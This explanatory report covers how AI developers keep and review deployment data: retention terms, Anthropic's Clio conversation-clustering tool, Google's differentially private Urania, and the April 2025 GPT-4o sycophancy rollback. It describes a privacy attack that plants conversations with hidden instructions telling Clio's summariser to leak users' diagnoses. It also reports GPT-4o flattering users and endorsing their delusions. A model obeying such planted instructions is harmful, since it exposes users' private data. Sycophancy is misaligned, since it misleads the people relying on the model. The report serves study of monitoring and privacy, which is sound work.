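# How frontier AI developers use deployment data in their own safety reviews

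## What developers record about deployed systems and who can read it

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what current systems can do. OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) are among the largest. People reach their models through chat applications, products that other businesses build on them, and an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests directly. All of this use leaves records on the developer's systems, collectively called deployment telemetry. Developers need these records to run the service, bill customers and enforce their rules.

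Telemetry also has a role in safety. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argue in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that developers' pre-release tests cannot fully predict a model's effects, because harm depends on what people do with the model and which tools they attach to it. Records of actual use can fill some of that gap, but only if the people responsible for safety see the right records before the company deletes them. Customers, however, have good reasons to want the company to store few records and read even fewer.

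### The records one request leaves

Suppose a person asks a chatbot for this week's developments in quantum computing. Asimov Addendum's *OpenAI’s Telemetry*, a newsletter article, follows that request through a model that can search the web. The system might split the question into two searches, remove duplicate sources, rank the rest and write an answer with citations. By the time the answer appears, the developer may hold several kinds of record:

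- Content, meaning the prompt (the question) and the output (the answer), along with any files the person attached.
- Metadata, or data about the request other than its text: the account, the time, the model, the location, and the number of tokens, which are the word fragments a model reads and writes.
- Scores from safety classifiers, automated systems that rate content for a defined kind of harm, such as help with weapons. A high score can produce a flag, a mark on a conversation or account that sends it for further review. Staff can add flags as well.
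- User feedback, such as a thumbs-down or a bug report.
- Tool calls, if the model works as an agent, which means that it acts through other software and does not only reply. Each web search in the example is a tool call, and a long task produces a whole sequence of them, the agent's action log.

Engineers use these records to compute usage metrics such as response times, error rates and requests per day. Users cannot easily check these metrics. The Asimov Addendum describes one attempt. Its author asked o3, an OpenAI model, for a profile of the author's own usage, received detailed figures, and compared them with counts from the exported chat history. Most of the figures disagreed. For example, o3 reported 24 active days in a month, while the export showed 29. The export contained conversations, uploaded images and ratings, but none of the metrics that OpenAI derives from them. A chatbot's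 description of its developer's telemetry is therefore poor evidence of what the developer holds.

OpenAI divides its API data slightly differently. Its abuse monitoring logs hold prompts, responses and classifier outputs, which it uses to enforce its usage policies. "Application state" is data that a feature must store to work, such as a saved conversation. "System data" covers account details, billing and usage statistics that contain no customer content. The distinction matters because privacy promises tend to cover only content. For example, OpenAI lets some customers choose the region where it stores their content, but not where it stores their system data.

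Much of an agent's work may happen on a customer's machine. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *API and data retention*, when Claude uses a tool that lets it operate a computer, the customer's environment captures and stores the screenshots and files. For agents that Anthropic hosts itself, session transcripts stay on Anthropic's systems until the customer deletes them. If an agent damages something, the developer may therefore have a full transcript or only the text that passed through the model, depending on where the agent ran.

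### What lies with customers, cloud providers and the outside world

Even a complete set of these records would describe only what passes through the developer's own systems. Stein and colleagues sort information about deployed AI into three categories, which differ in who usually holds the data.

Model integration and usage data show which companies build a model into products, in which sectors and regions, and how many requests they send. The model host, the organisation that runs the model on its servers, usually has these figures. They are commercially sensitive because a breakdown by sector or region could show competitors where demand is unmet.

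Application usage data show what people do with a product, such as screening CVs or using it as a substitute for therapy, and how far the product lets the model use tools. The company that built the application usually holds this information. Impact and incident data cover the results of that use, such as discrimination in hiring, lost jobs, a cyberattack or a near-miss. A developer's logs may contain the request that led to a harm but rarely record the harm itself. Most evidence of impacts and incidents comes from outside the supply chain, through surveys of affected people, employment statistics and reports to incident databases.

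One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI develops, hosts and sells ChatGPT, so it alone has the first two categories for that product. For Duolingo Max, a language-learning application that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4, those categories are split between Duolingo and the host. Duolingo receives its users' data, and the host also processes it, but users and application developers often expect the host not to look at it. The host may also see the text of a request without knowing who sent it or why.

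Customers can use Claude through Anthropic's own API or through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the route affects which company is legally the data processor (the company that handles data on the customer's behalf). Anthropic states that Amazon is the processor on Amazon Bedrock, while Anthropic is the processor on Claude Platform on AWS, a separate service that customers also reach through Amazon. Anthropic's safety staff can therefore have different records of two identical requests to the same model, depending on which service the customer signed up for.

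Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, can lose all view of how those models are used, because a downloaded copy sends nothing back. A cloud company that hosts a copy receives usage data, but when a person runs one on private hardware, nobody else has any record. A developer's safety review that depends on telemetry therefore covers, in practice, only hosted models. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on AI models while they run, and judged that fifteen already had commercial technology behind them. However, his ratings draw on evidence from commercial providers, and he treats local deployment as a limit on the mechanisms' coverage.

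### How long content lasts

A retention period is how long a company stores content before deleting it. Companies often revise their terms and do not always date them. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and its article on staff access to consumer chats show only how many days ago they were last edited. OpenAI (2026) dated its commitments to business customers 8 January. OpenAI's entry in Slack's app directory adds a minimum retention period. Usercentrics, a privacy-software vendor, gives a secondhand account of staff access to OpenAI's business products. That account may be out of date, since it uses a plan name (ChatGPT Team) that no longer appears in OpenAI's January list.

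Anthropic does not date its pages for customers. These include *How long do you store my data?* for consumers, *How long do you store my organization's data?* for businesses, and the page on staff access to consumer chats.

Google's consumer figures come from sources with different dates. Google (2025) gave retention periods of three years and 72 hours in the March 2025 version of its Gemini privacy hub, and Google (2026) described human review in the version of 5 May 2026. The 18-month default comes from ConductAtlas' *Three-Year Conversation Retention Period*, an automated summary from April 2026. This summary deserves some caution because it presents the 72-hour rule as new a year after Google published it. Google has separate terms for Workspace, its business suite. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, covered the Google API in an August 2026 comparison of the three companies' terms.

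| Service | Ordinary retention of content | Default human access | Date of terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumer chat | Saved chats: until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days. Temporary chats: up to 30 days | Authorised staff and contractors, for abuse or security cases, support and troubleshooting, legal matters and, unless the user opts out, model improvement | – |
| OpenAI, business chat | Customer's choice on Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare plans; 90-day minimum in the Slack entry | Enterprise: staff, to resolve incidents, recover chats with permission or comply with law (Usercentrics) | January 2026 |
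| OpenAI, API | Up to 30 days in abuse monitoring logs; longer for some features | Staff, for engineering support, abuse investigations and legal compliance (Usercentrics) | Late September 2026 or after |
| Anthropic, consumer chat | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training | None, unless the user shares a chat as feedback or designated Trust & Safety staff need it to enforce policy | – |
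| Anthropic, business chat | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; organisations can set their own policy | No rule in the retention terms | – |
| Anthropic, API | Up to 30 days | No rule in the retention terms | – |
| Google, consumer chat | 18 months by default; up to 3 years for chats that reviewers have read; up to 72 hours with activity saving off | Human reviewers, who may still see chats for protection purposes with activity saving off | March 2025 to May 2026 |
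| Google, business chat | Administrator's choice, such as 3 months, 18 months, 3 years or no limit; up to 72 hours with history off | No rule in the retention terms | – |
| Google, API (Business Standard) | No general period in days; up to 3 days for some search queries, 30 days for requests that use Google Maps | Google may log prompts for abuse monitoring; no rule on who reads them | August 2026 |

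Anthropic's two accounts of how long it keeps API data don't fully agree. On its privacy page, the company commits to deleting inputs and outputs within 30 days. In its developer documentation, it says it does not retain conversation content by default, except for its most capable models. But in the console where customers configure retention, the 30-day setting is labeled "Standard data retention". It seems safest to treat 30 days as a maximum and not to assume that any given conversation will be kept that long.

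These periods change a great deal when a chat is flagged or a user gives feedback. If Anthropic's classifiers flag a chat as violating its usage policy, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. It keeps data from user feedback for five years. Anthropic may therefore hold a score for up to five years after it can no longer read the conversation. It could use such scores to count past violations, but not to check whether the classifier was right about them.

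Agent records have their own retention periods. Anthropic and OpenAI both let business customers retrieve records of their own staff's use. Anthropic's version keeps transcripts of local sessions with agents such as Claude Code, its programming tool, for six years by default. OpenAI's platform for these logs keeps them for 30 days, and a customer that wants a longer history has to download them continuously. A customer may therefore hold a longer history of its agents' activity than the developer does.

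Some API customers get stricter terms called zero data retention (ZDR), under which the developer does not store their prompts and outputs after processing the request. OpenAI grants ZDR only on approval. It also offers Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps content out of the abuse logs but lets the customer use features that store data. OpenAI and Anthropic both make exceptions to ZDR. If an OpenAI scan detects possible child sexual abuse material in an image, the company retains the image for manual review regardless of the contract. Anthropic may keep a ZDR customer's flagged content for up to two years. Its ZDR terms also exclude features that need storage, such as batch jobs, which it keeps for 29 days. Anthropic does not offer ZDR for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models, unless it expressly authorises an exception.

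### Which teams want the data, and in what form

An archived version of Anthropic's privacy policy lists these purposes for processing personal data: preventing abuse, resolving security issues, fixing errors, conducting research, and handling disputes and legal obligations. These purposes correspond fairly well to teams.

Product engineers check whether the service works, usually from metrics and traces (step-by-step records of how the system handled a request), though they may need the conversation itself to reproduce a fault. Trust and safety teams enforce the usage policy, working mainly from flags. They decide whether a violation occurred and warn or ban accounts. Security teams look for stolen accounts, intrusions and attacks that use the model. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for incident response at frontier developers, argues that security teams will need analysis tools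 suited to AI systems, because general guidance on ranking incidents will not be enough to sort the large number of incidents that could occur.

Alignment researchers, who study whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended, look in deployment data for evidence that a model deceived its user, ignored an instruction or exceeded its permissions. A classifier that looks for dangerous requests may miss all of these, since the user has often asked for something harmless. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in a report on safeguards that automated detection can help detect misalignment as well as misuse, but someone has to build the detector for that purpose. Policy staff want trends that show whether the usage rules still fit how people use the models. Lawyers need records for disputes, court orders and the reports that legislation in the EU and the United States requires.

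These teams do not all need the same kind of access. Access to aggregates means seeing counts, rates and summaries over many conversations without opening the originals. Anthropic's Clio, which groups conversations by topic, provides this kind of access. Access to flagged items means reading particular conversations that a classifier, a user or a colleague has marked. Access to raw records means being able to open or sample any stored conversation, flagged or not. Raw access is the most intrusive, but it is also the only kind that lets a reviewer find a problem nobody had thought to count or build a classifier for.

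OpenAI has recently added an automated review, called Private Safety Processing, for misuse that shows up only across many requests, such as hundreds of slightly different prompts from someone trying to get past a safeguard. Such cross-request monitoring normally requires storing the requests. Business Standard reports that OpenAI's software instead analyses related requests from a zero-data-retention (ZDR) customer and sends OpenAI a limited signal about the type of activity, without showing staff the prompts. The customer can investigate in its own systems and may share what it finds to appeal a sanction. This preserves confidentiality, but a researcher who doubts the signal cannot read the underlying requests unless the customer agrees.

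The companies have published much less about which team may see what. OpenAI lists the purposes for which people may open consumer chats and states that it logs every access, but that page doesn't name the teams or give a headcount. One listed purpose, "improving model performance," might or might not cover an alignment researcher's work. Anthropic is more specific about consumer chats and names designated members of its Trust & Safety team among those who may see them. *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* adds a small number of people involved in model training, who see chats only with the user's permission and after Anthropic has removed the link to the user's ID. Anthropic also says it may use flagged conversations to advance its safety research. On a literal reading, an alignment researcher at Anthropic could not open a consumer chat that was neither flagged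 nor shared with the user's permission. Neither company states on these pages who approves exceptions or how often staff open raw records.

### Periodic review, continuous review and internal deployment

A periodic review is a safety assessment that a developer makes at set intervals or before a release. Continuous review is ongoing analysis of telemetry that can trigger action at any time, such as a ban, a new filter or the withdrawal of a model. *Deployment Corrections* recommends that developers continuously monitor models already in use, test them periodically, and use the results to revise their threat models (accounts of who might cause harm and how). Both ideas are also found outside AI. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most risk management standards include monitoring and review as an activity that cuts across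 the separate stages.

Short retention limits quarterly reviews more than continuous monitoring. Continuous monitoring reads content as it arrives or soon after, so a 30-day limit has little effect on it unless someone spreads an attack over months. But if a developer deletes API content after 30 days, roughly two-thirds of the quarter's conversations are gone when a quarterly review begins. From the earlier months, reviewers have only flagged items, scores and whatever aggregates someone chose to compute at the time. They can check whether the surviving flags were correct, but they cannot look for what the classifiers missed. To estimate that, the developer would have to sample unflagged conversations before they are deleted, which requires raw access, and for ZDR customers there is ordinarily nothing to sample. Saved consumer chats last longer, but users decide which ones to keep.

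Many of these limits do not apply to internal deployment, the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems. The company is the developer, host, application provider and user, so no customer contract restricts its safety staff's access to the logs. Those logs may also matter more than most, because an internal agent can have access to the company's own code and servers. The terms in the table are promises to customers and do not cover internal use, and a developer can set or change its retention and access rules for that use without publishing them.

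## Anthropic's Clio and the study of conversations in aggregate

Anthropic's Clio is the best-documented system for studying conversations in aggregate. It uses Claude to summarise each conversation in a sample, groups similar summaries, and gives analysts a description and a count for each group. The paper *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) includes the system's design, its prompts and Anthropic's own tests of it.

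One aim of Clio was to find uses of Claude that nobody had anticipated or built a classifier for. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running it on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, so cost is unlikely to stop a developer from running it every week.

### From one conversation to a group

Suppose a tenant called Marta asks Claude to help her write to her landlord, Halloran Lettings, about mould in her flat in Leeds. She mentions that her eight-year-old son has asthma.

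Clio starts with a random sample of conversations. For its published research, Anthropic sampled consumer chats and left out those of business customers. Analysts can narrow the sample by having Claude answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation, such as whether it concerns an election.

If Marta's conversation is in the sample, Clio next extracts its "facets", attributes such as the user's request, the language, the number of turns and how concerning the content is on a scale from 1 to 5. Ordinary code counts the turns, and a small model (Claude 3 Haiku in the 2024 version) extracts the rest. Its prompt tells it to leave out names, places and anything else that could identify a person. Marta's request might become "write a letter to a landlord about mould in a rented flat". The model should drop Marta, Halloran Lettings and Leeds, but it could easily keep the child's asthma, because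 that isn't a name and it explains why the letter is urgent.

Another model then turns the summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that places it close to texts with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm divides the embeddings into k groups, where k is chosen in advance, by assigning each embedding to the nearest of k centres and adjusting the centres until they settle. Marta's summary would probably join summaries of other letters about repairs. Anthropic keeps its values of k secret because an abuser could use them to work out how much activity would be too little to form its own group.

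Clio then discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. The account minimum matters because one person might have a hundred conversations about the same unusual problem. Tamkin and colleagues do not give either minimum.

A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, describes each surviving group. It receives 50 summaries from inside the group and the 50 nearest ones outside it, and writes a short title and a two-sentence description that distinguish the group from its neighbours. Marta's group might be titled "Write complaint letters to landlords about repairs". Anthropic again instructs the model to leave out private information. As a last check, the same model, prompted as an "auditor", rates each description for privacy. A score of 1 means the text could identify an individual, 3 means it narrows the possibilities to a few thousand people, and 5 means it identifies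 nobody. Clio removes groups that score below 3.

A large sample produces thousands of groups, so Claude also arranges them in a hierarchy. It proposes broader categories, merges duplicates, assigns each group to the best match and renames the categories to fit their contents. Marta's group might go under "Help with housing problems", and that category under "Give practical and legal advice". An analyst doing research can browse the hierarchy as a tree or a map, but cannot open Marta's conversation or its summary.

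### Tests of accuracy and privacy

Anthropic staff checked several stages of Clio's analysis by hand. They compared 200 conversations with their summaries, half chosen at random and half flagged by safety classifiers, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors were in long conversations, where the summary left out some of the requests. They also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to groups. On average, 3% of the conversations in a group did not clearly belong there.

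To test the whole pipeline on conversations whose topics were already known, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude generate 19,476 conversations about 20 broad topics in 15 languages. Clio summarised and grouped these without the topic labels, then assigned each group to one of the 20 topics. Its accuracy was 94%, compared with 5% for random guessing. On another set of 19,488 conversations about 18 harmful or unethical topics, such as drug manufacturing, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attribute the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which also lowered the quality of the test conversations, and partly to overlap between the topics.

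These figures probably overstate how well Clio would do in a safety investigation. The researchers supplied the correct list of topics for the final step, and each topic had about a thousand conversations. An investigator looking for a new kind of misuse has no such list, and the misuse may account for only a few conversations in a million.

In the privacy audit, the auditor scored material from three stages of the pipeline. About 10% of raw conversations scored 1 or 2, meaning they could identify a person or a small group. After summarisation, this fell to about 1.5%. Almost all the final descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4. The sample size is uncertain because Tamkin and colleagues give 5,000 conversations in their text and 25,000 in their table of runs.

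Anthropic tested the auditor separately on 1,237 examples, about half of which contained invented private details, and it classified 98% correctly. However, Clio uses the same kind of auditor to filter its descriptions and to grade the result, so a private detail that the auditor doesn't detect would pass both times. The audit also used ordinary conversations, in which nobody was trying to defeat the protections.

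### Safety investigations and the link back to accounts

When Anthropic uses Clio for safety, it removes some of the tool's privacy protections. Safety runs have no minimum group sizes and no final audit, and staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. The privacy audit is therefore a poor guide to what these runs reveal.

Anthropic relies on access controls instead, allowing only a small number of authorised staff to see the results of safety runs. If a group looks suspicious, designated members of the Trust & Safety team may read the flagged conversations in a secure environment. The company does not automatically ban accounts that appear in a suspicious Clio group, since some of their users may have done nothing wrong. Safety runs also cover part of the traffic on Anthropic's own API, but exclude certain accounts, such as trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements.

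Clio's clearest successes involved coordinated abuse. In one case, it found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that someone was operating them together, and removed them. Clio also exposed a network of accounts that used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and several accounts reselling access to Claude. Because Clio compares meanings, this form of cross-request monitoring can catch requests whose wording varies too much for a simple text search.

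Anthropic also used Clio when it expected surprises. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer. Staff ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude did so, and used the results to refine their safeguards and act against some accounts. Before the US elections that year, they used Clio to group conversations about politics and voting. Many groups were harmless, such as explanations of the political system. Others led staff to run Clio again, do some manual review and remove accounts, mostly for producing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules prohibit. Tamkin and colleagues do not report how many accounts were removed in either case, so it is hard to judge how much Clio helped.

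Clio's third safety use was to find errors in Anthropic's existing classifiers. The researchers had Claude score 500,000 conversations from two weeks in autumn 2024 for how concerning they were. For each group of similar conversations, they compared the average score with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the disagreements pointed to classifier errors. The classifiers had wrongly flagged CV advice, programming questions related to security, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons. They had often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of a group of role-play conversations on sensitive themes.

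This method can show what the classifiers missed, but it uses Claude's concern score as the ground truth. That score correlated well with human judgements (0.84) on the 200 conversations that staff checked, but the comparison will not reveal a kind of harm that both Claude and the classifiers miss.

### Differential privacy and what it costs

Clio's privacy protections have no mathematical guarantee. They depend on models following instructions and on groups being large enough to hide their members. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that formal guarantees are difficult to apply to rich written descriptions. In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google (2025) point out that such protections may not work as well with future models, and they built an alternative based on differential privacy.

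Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what an analysis publishes. Let x and x′ be two datasets that differ by a single record, such as a sample with and without Marta's conversation. Let M be the analysis, which includes some randomness, and let E be any set of possible results, such as all reports that mention asthma. The analysis is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every E:

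Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much more likely a result can become when one record is added or removed. The limit is a factor of e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε is 1. A report that had a 1% chance of mentioning asthma without Marta's conversation would then have at most about a 2.7% chance with it, so a reader who saw the word could conclude very little about her. When ε is 10, the factor is about 22,000, and the bound offers little protection on its own. Delta (δ) is an extra probability allowed on top of that factor. Analysts set it very low, for example at 0.00001.

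Nothing people later do with the published result can weaken the guarantee, so Urania can use a language model to write its descriptions, as long as the model works only from material that is already protected.

Urania follows steps similar to Clio's. It finds the centres of the groups with a differentially private version of k-means, adds random noise to the size of each group, and skips groups that fall below a threshold. For a sample of conversations in each group, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model then writes a description from the most frequent keywords, without access to the conversations. Marta's conversation might add one to the counts for "landlord" and "letter", but her own words could not be copied into the description.

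Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chats. Anthropic had not released Clio's code, so the researchers built a simplified version for comparison and measured how many of its topics Urania also found. The total ε in the table is the sum of the ε values they allowed for the centres, group sizes, keyword counts and keyword list.

| Privacy setting | Total ε | Topics recovered |
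|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 91% |
| Very low | 17 | 72% |
| Low | 14 | 46% |
| Medium | 8 | 27% |
| High | 5 | 8% |

Even at the "high" setting, the formula allows one conversation to make a result about 148 times more likely. Urania therefore lost most of the topics well before its guarantee became strong. The formula describes the worst case, and actual leakage may be much lower, but a developer that chose Urania for its guarantee would have to accept that loss. Liu and colleagues attribute much of it to the private k-means step, which produced fewer usable groups as the noise increased. They think better algorithms might help.

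The quality of the descriptions suffered less. When language models compared the two systems' descriptions, they chose Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026), a later Google study that uses Urania, cites this result as evidence that the method extracts meaningful insights. But when a model scored the descriptions separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5, so Urania beat a weak competitor. Urania's privacy guarantee covers one conversation at a time, so a person who discusses the same illness in twenty conversations gets less protection.

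Few alternatives offer a comparable guarantee. *SHIP* (2026) compares five methods, including Urania, and leaves out most others because they do not provide differential privacy throughout.

### Wider use in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has kept Clio's original approach and given more people access to the results. Liu and colleagues note that in 2025 researchers applied Clio to more than four million Claude conversations to study the economic tasks people used Claude for. By August 2026, Anthropic had renamed the system Anthropic Insights and completed a pilot with outside researchers, which it describes in its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026).

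The partners were METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and research groups at Stanford and Oxford. They wrote the questions, and Anthropic ran each study on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. METR's sample came from Claude Code and spanned the release of a new model, so that METR could compare usage before and after. The sample included only consumers who had allowed Anthropic to use their data to improve its models.

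The partners received descriptions and counts but never saw conversations. Anthropic staff read every description first, and removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study, including some that explained how users had got around safeguards. The partners were free to publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic. The partnerships began in February and the company published the results in August, a pace that might suit a periodic review but is far too slow for continuous monitoring.

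Anthropic also gave the partners a guide to reading the results, in which it warned that Claude answers whatever question the researchers ask about each conversation, even when the conversation contains little evidence for an answer. If they ask what went wrong, Claude will report a problem. It may label a correct answer given without hedging as "overconfidence", or agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". The prompts for describing groups of conversations add to this tendency to report problems, because Anthropic wrote them to highlight harmful behaviour.

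The accuracy figures from 2024 apply to conversation topics. Tamkin and colleagues did not validate Clio's answers to questions about Claude's behaviour or a user's emotional state. An alignment researcher could therefore use Clio to find possible examples of deception, but not to estimate how often Claude deceives people. Anthropic recommends fixed categories, with an option for "nothing notable", for measuring how common a behaviour is. Two runs on the same data will produce different open-ended groups, so a change in a group's size from one quarter to the next may not reflect a change in the conversations.

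### An attack on Clio's privacy

Before it published the pilot data, Anthropic asked privacy researchers at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the group descriptions. The researchers had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits. They did not identify anyone, although they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes in response.

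The Imperial team worked from the finished descriptions. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) studied an attacker who also plants conversations in the data. Kairouz also co-wrote *Urania*, so he has some stake in the comparison. The researchers built local copies of Clio and did not attack Anthropic's live system.

The researchers describe an attacker who knows a few facts about someone, such as age, gender and a symptom, and wants to learn that person's diagnosis. The attacker plants conversations that resemble the target's and contain hidden instructions to repeat private details. If the minimum group size is 50, as the researchers assume, 49 planted conversations and one from a genuine user are enough to form a group that passes Clio's size check.

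For each test, the researchers added one of 100 synthetic medical conversations to 1,000 chats from WildChat, a public dataset. An attacker who guessed the diagnosis from the known facts alone was right 22% of the time. The best version of the attack was right 39% of the time against a copy of Clio that ran on Claude models, and 81% of the time against a copy that ran on Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba.

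The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from the Qwen copy, in a variant where the attacker answers only when confident. With the Claude copy, the attacker in that variant answered for 17% of targets, all correctly. The rate also depends on dataset size. With 100,000 chats and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it fell to 2% for the Claude copy, again with no wrong answers.

When the researchers gave Clio's auditor 163 descriptions from which they had extracted a diagnosis, it flagged none of them and gave more than half the top privacy score. Its explanations described age, gender and common illnesses as general information that identified nobody. But someone who already knows most of those facts about a neighbour can still use the description to learn the rest.

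Damien Desfontaines, who writes about differential privacy on his blog *Ted is writing things*, says specialists have known for decades that minimum group sizes are vulnerable to planted records. He was more surprised by the auditor's failure, and sees the case as another example of how easily people overestimate improvised privacy protections.

Urania resisted the attack better, even at privacy settings too weak for normal use. With ε at 25, the attack's confident answers were right 48% of the time on the Claude version, compared with 100% for Clio. With ε at 50, they were right 65% of the time.

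Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical. It publishes the dates of a sample only after the study, so an attacker would not know when to plant conversations. Any planted conversations would also have to be randomly sampled and get past human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, may learn about a study's design in advance. They also argue that the audit should have assumed an attacker who can add conversations.

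Sampling makes a large difference. Suppose that Anthropic samples 250,000 conversations from a total of 50 million (an invented figure), or one in 200. An attacker would have to plant about 9,800 conversations for 49 to reach the sample, and the target's own conversation would have a one in 200 chance of being included, whereas in the experiments it was always included. The risk to any particular person in a published study therefore seems low, but because of the sampling. The experiments give little reason to trust the auditor if an attack gets past the sampling.

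OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have related systems. OpenAI sorts chats into preset categories and publishes only results that cover at least 100 users, so a private detail is less likely to appear in a description. Annamalai and colleagues argue that all three systems are vulnerable to some version of the attack, but did not test them.

### Why rare cases disappear

Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, even very serious behaviour such as a single instance of extreme misuse. One reason is its minimum group size.

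Suppose people have 100 million conversations with a model in a month, and 2,000 of them involve planning a poisoning. An analyst takes a random sample of one million, which will contain about 20 of these. If the minimum group size is 50, Clio will discard the 20 conversations even if it groups them perfectly. There would have to be about 5,000 such conversations in the month for the analyst to expect 50 in the sample. A single such conversation would have a 99% chance of being left out of the sample.

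Clio could also put the 20 conversations in a larger group, for example with 2,000 harmless questions about household chemicals. The model that describes the group receives 50 summaries chosen at random, and there is about a 60% chance that none of the 20 is among them. Even if one is, the model is instructed to write a title that reflects most of the group. The analyst would see a group of 2,020 conversations about household chemicals.

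Safety runs solve part of this problem because they have no minimum group size, so a group of 20 can stay in the results. Staff can also filter the sample first, as they did for the elections, so that dangerous conversations make up a larger share of it. But the filter has to recognise those conversations, so it has the same weakness of classifiers that Clio was meant to address. Filtering works best when a developer already knows what it is looking for, as OpenAI did when it estimated how many ChatGPT users were in distress.

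Differential privacy makes rare cases even harder to find. When Liu and colleagues moved from the weakest privacy setting to the next weakest, the number of groups fell by 11%, but the share of topics recovered fell by 36%. They suspect the method was systematically dropping certain kinds of conversation, but could not tell which.

The definition limits what a report can reveal about a single case. Suppose a report would never mention a poisoning plot unless the plotter's conversation was in the data. The probability on the right-hand side of the formula is then zero, so the chance that the report mentions the plot is at most δ. If δ is 0.00001, the plot will go unreported at least 99,999 times out of 100,000. Better algorithms cannot change this, because a report that reliably exposed one dangerous user could also expose one sick user. To find the plotter, a developer needs a process that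 can single out one conversation, which is why Anthropic's safety runs keep the link to accounts.

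## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Tools like Clio summarise what people discuss with a model. Developers also rely on simpler aggregates, such as how many replies users rate highly and how many users return the next day. They can collect these product metrics quickly and without reading any conversations. In April 2025, OpenAI treated such metrics as decisive when it chose to release an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated chatbot flattered users and endorsed their mistaken beliefs, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after its release.

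Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the subject describes it as a model's pursuit of human approval, for example by appealing to the quirks of the people who rate its answers instead of improving the answers.

### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, on 29 April and blamed too much reliance on short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May and described in detail how the company trains and reviews updates. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who had called the April statement relatively thin, compared the longer one to a good postmortem of a service outage.

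OpenAI started rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention only "subtle changes" to the model's responses, meant to make it more proactive and better at guiding conversations. According to Neowin (2025), the company shared no new benchmark results because the improvements were hard to quantify.

Users started complaining almost at once. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a user who asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it had potential. VentureBeat (2025) described more serious examples, with widespread reports that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas.

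OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. A system prompt is quick to change but, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), affects a model's outputs less than further training does. On Monday OpenAI therefore began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported on 29 April that free users had the earlier version back and that paying users would get it later that day.

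### User ratings as a training signal

OpenAI says its updates start with a model that has already learned from a large body of text, which it then trains on examples of good answers. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals and gives each a weight. The signals measure things such as whether an answer is correct and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's public statement of how its models should behave.

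The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to favor answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Someone asks about a poor business plan, and the model writes two replies. The candid reply scores 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.5 on predicted user approval. The flattering reply scores 0.4 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the candid reply scores higher overall, 0.66 to 0.50, and training makes candour more likely. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.65 to 0.60, and training makes flattery more likely even if nobody intended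 it.

OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not blame the ratings alone. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but the company suspected that together they made the model sycophantic.

### The evidence before release

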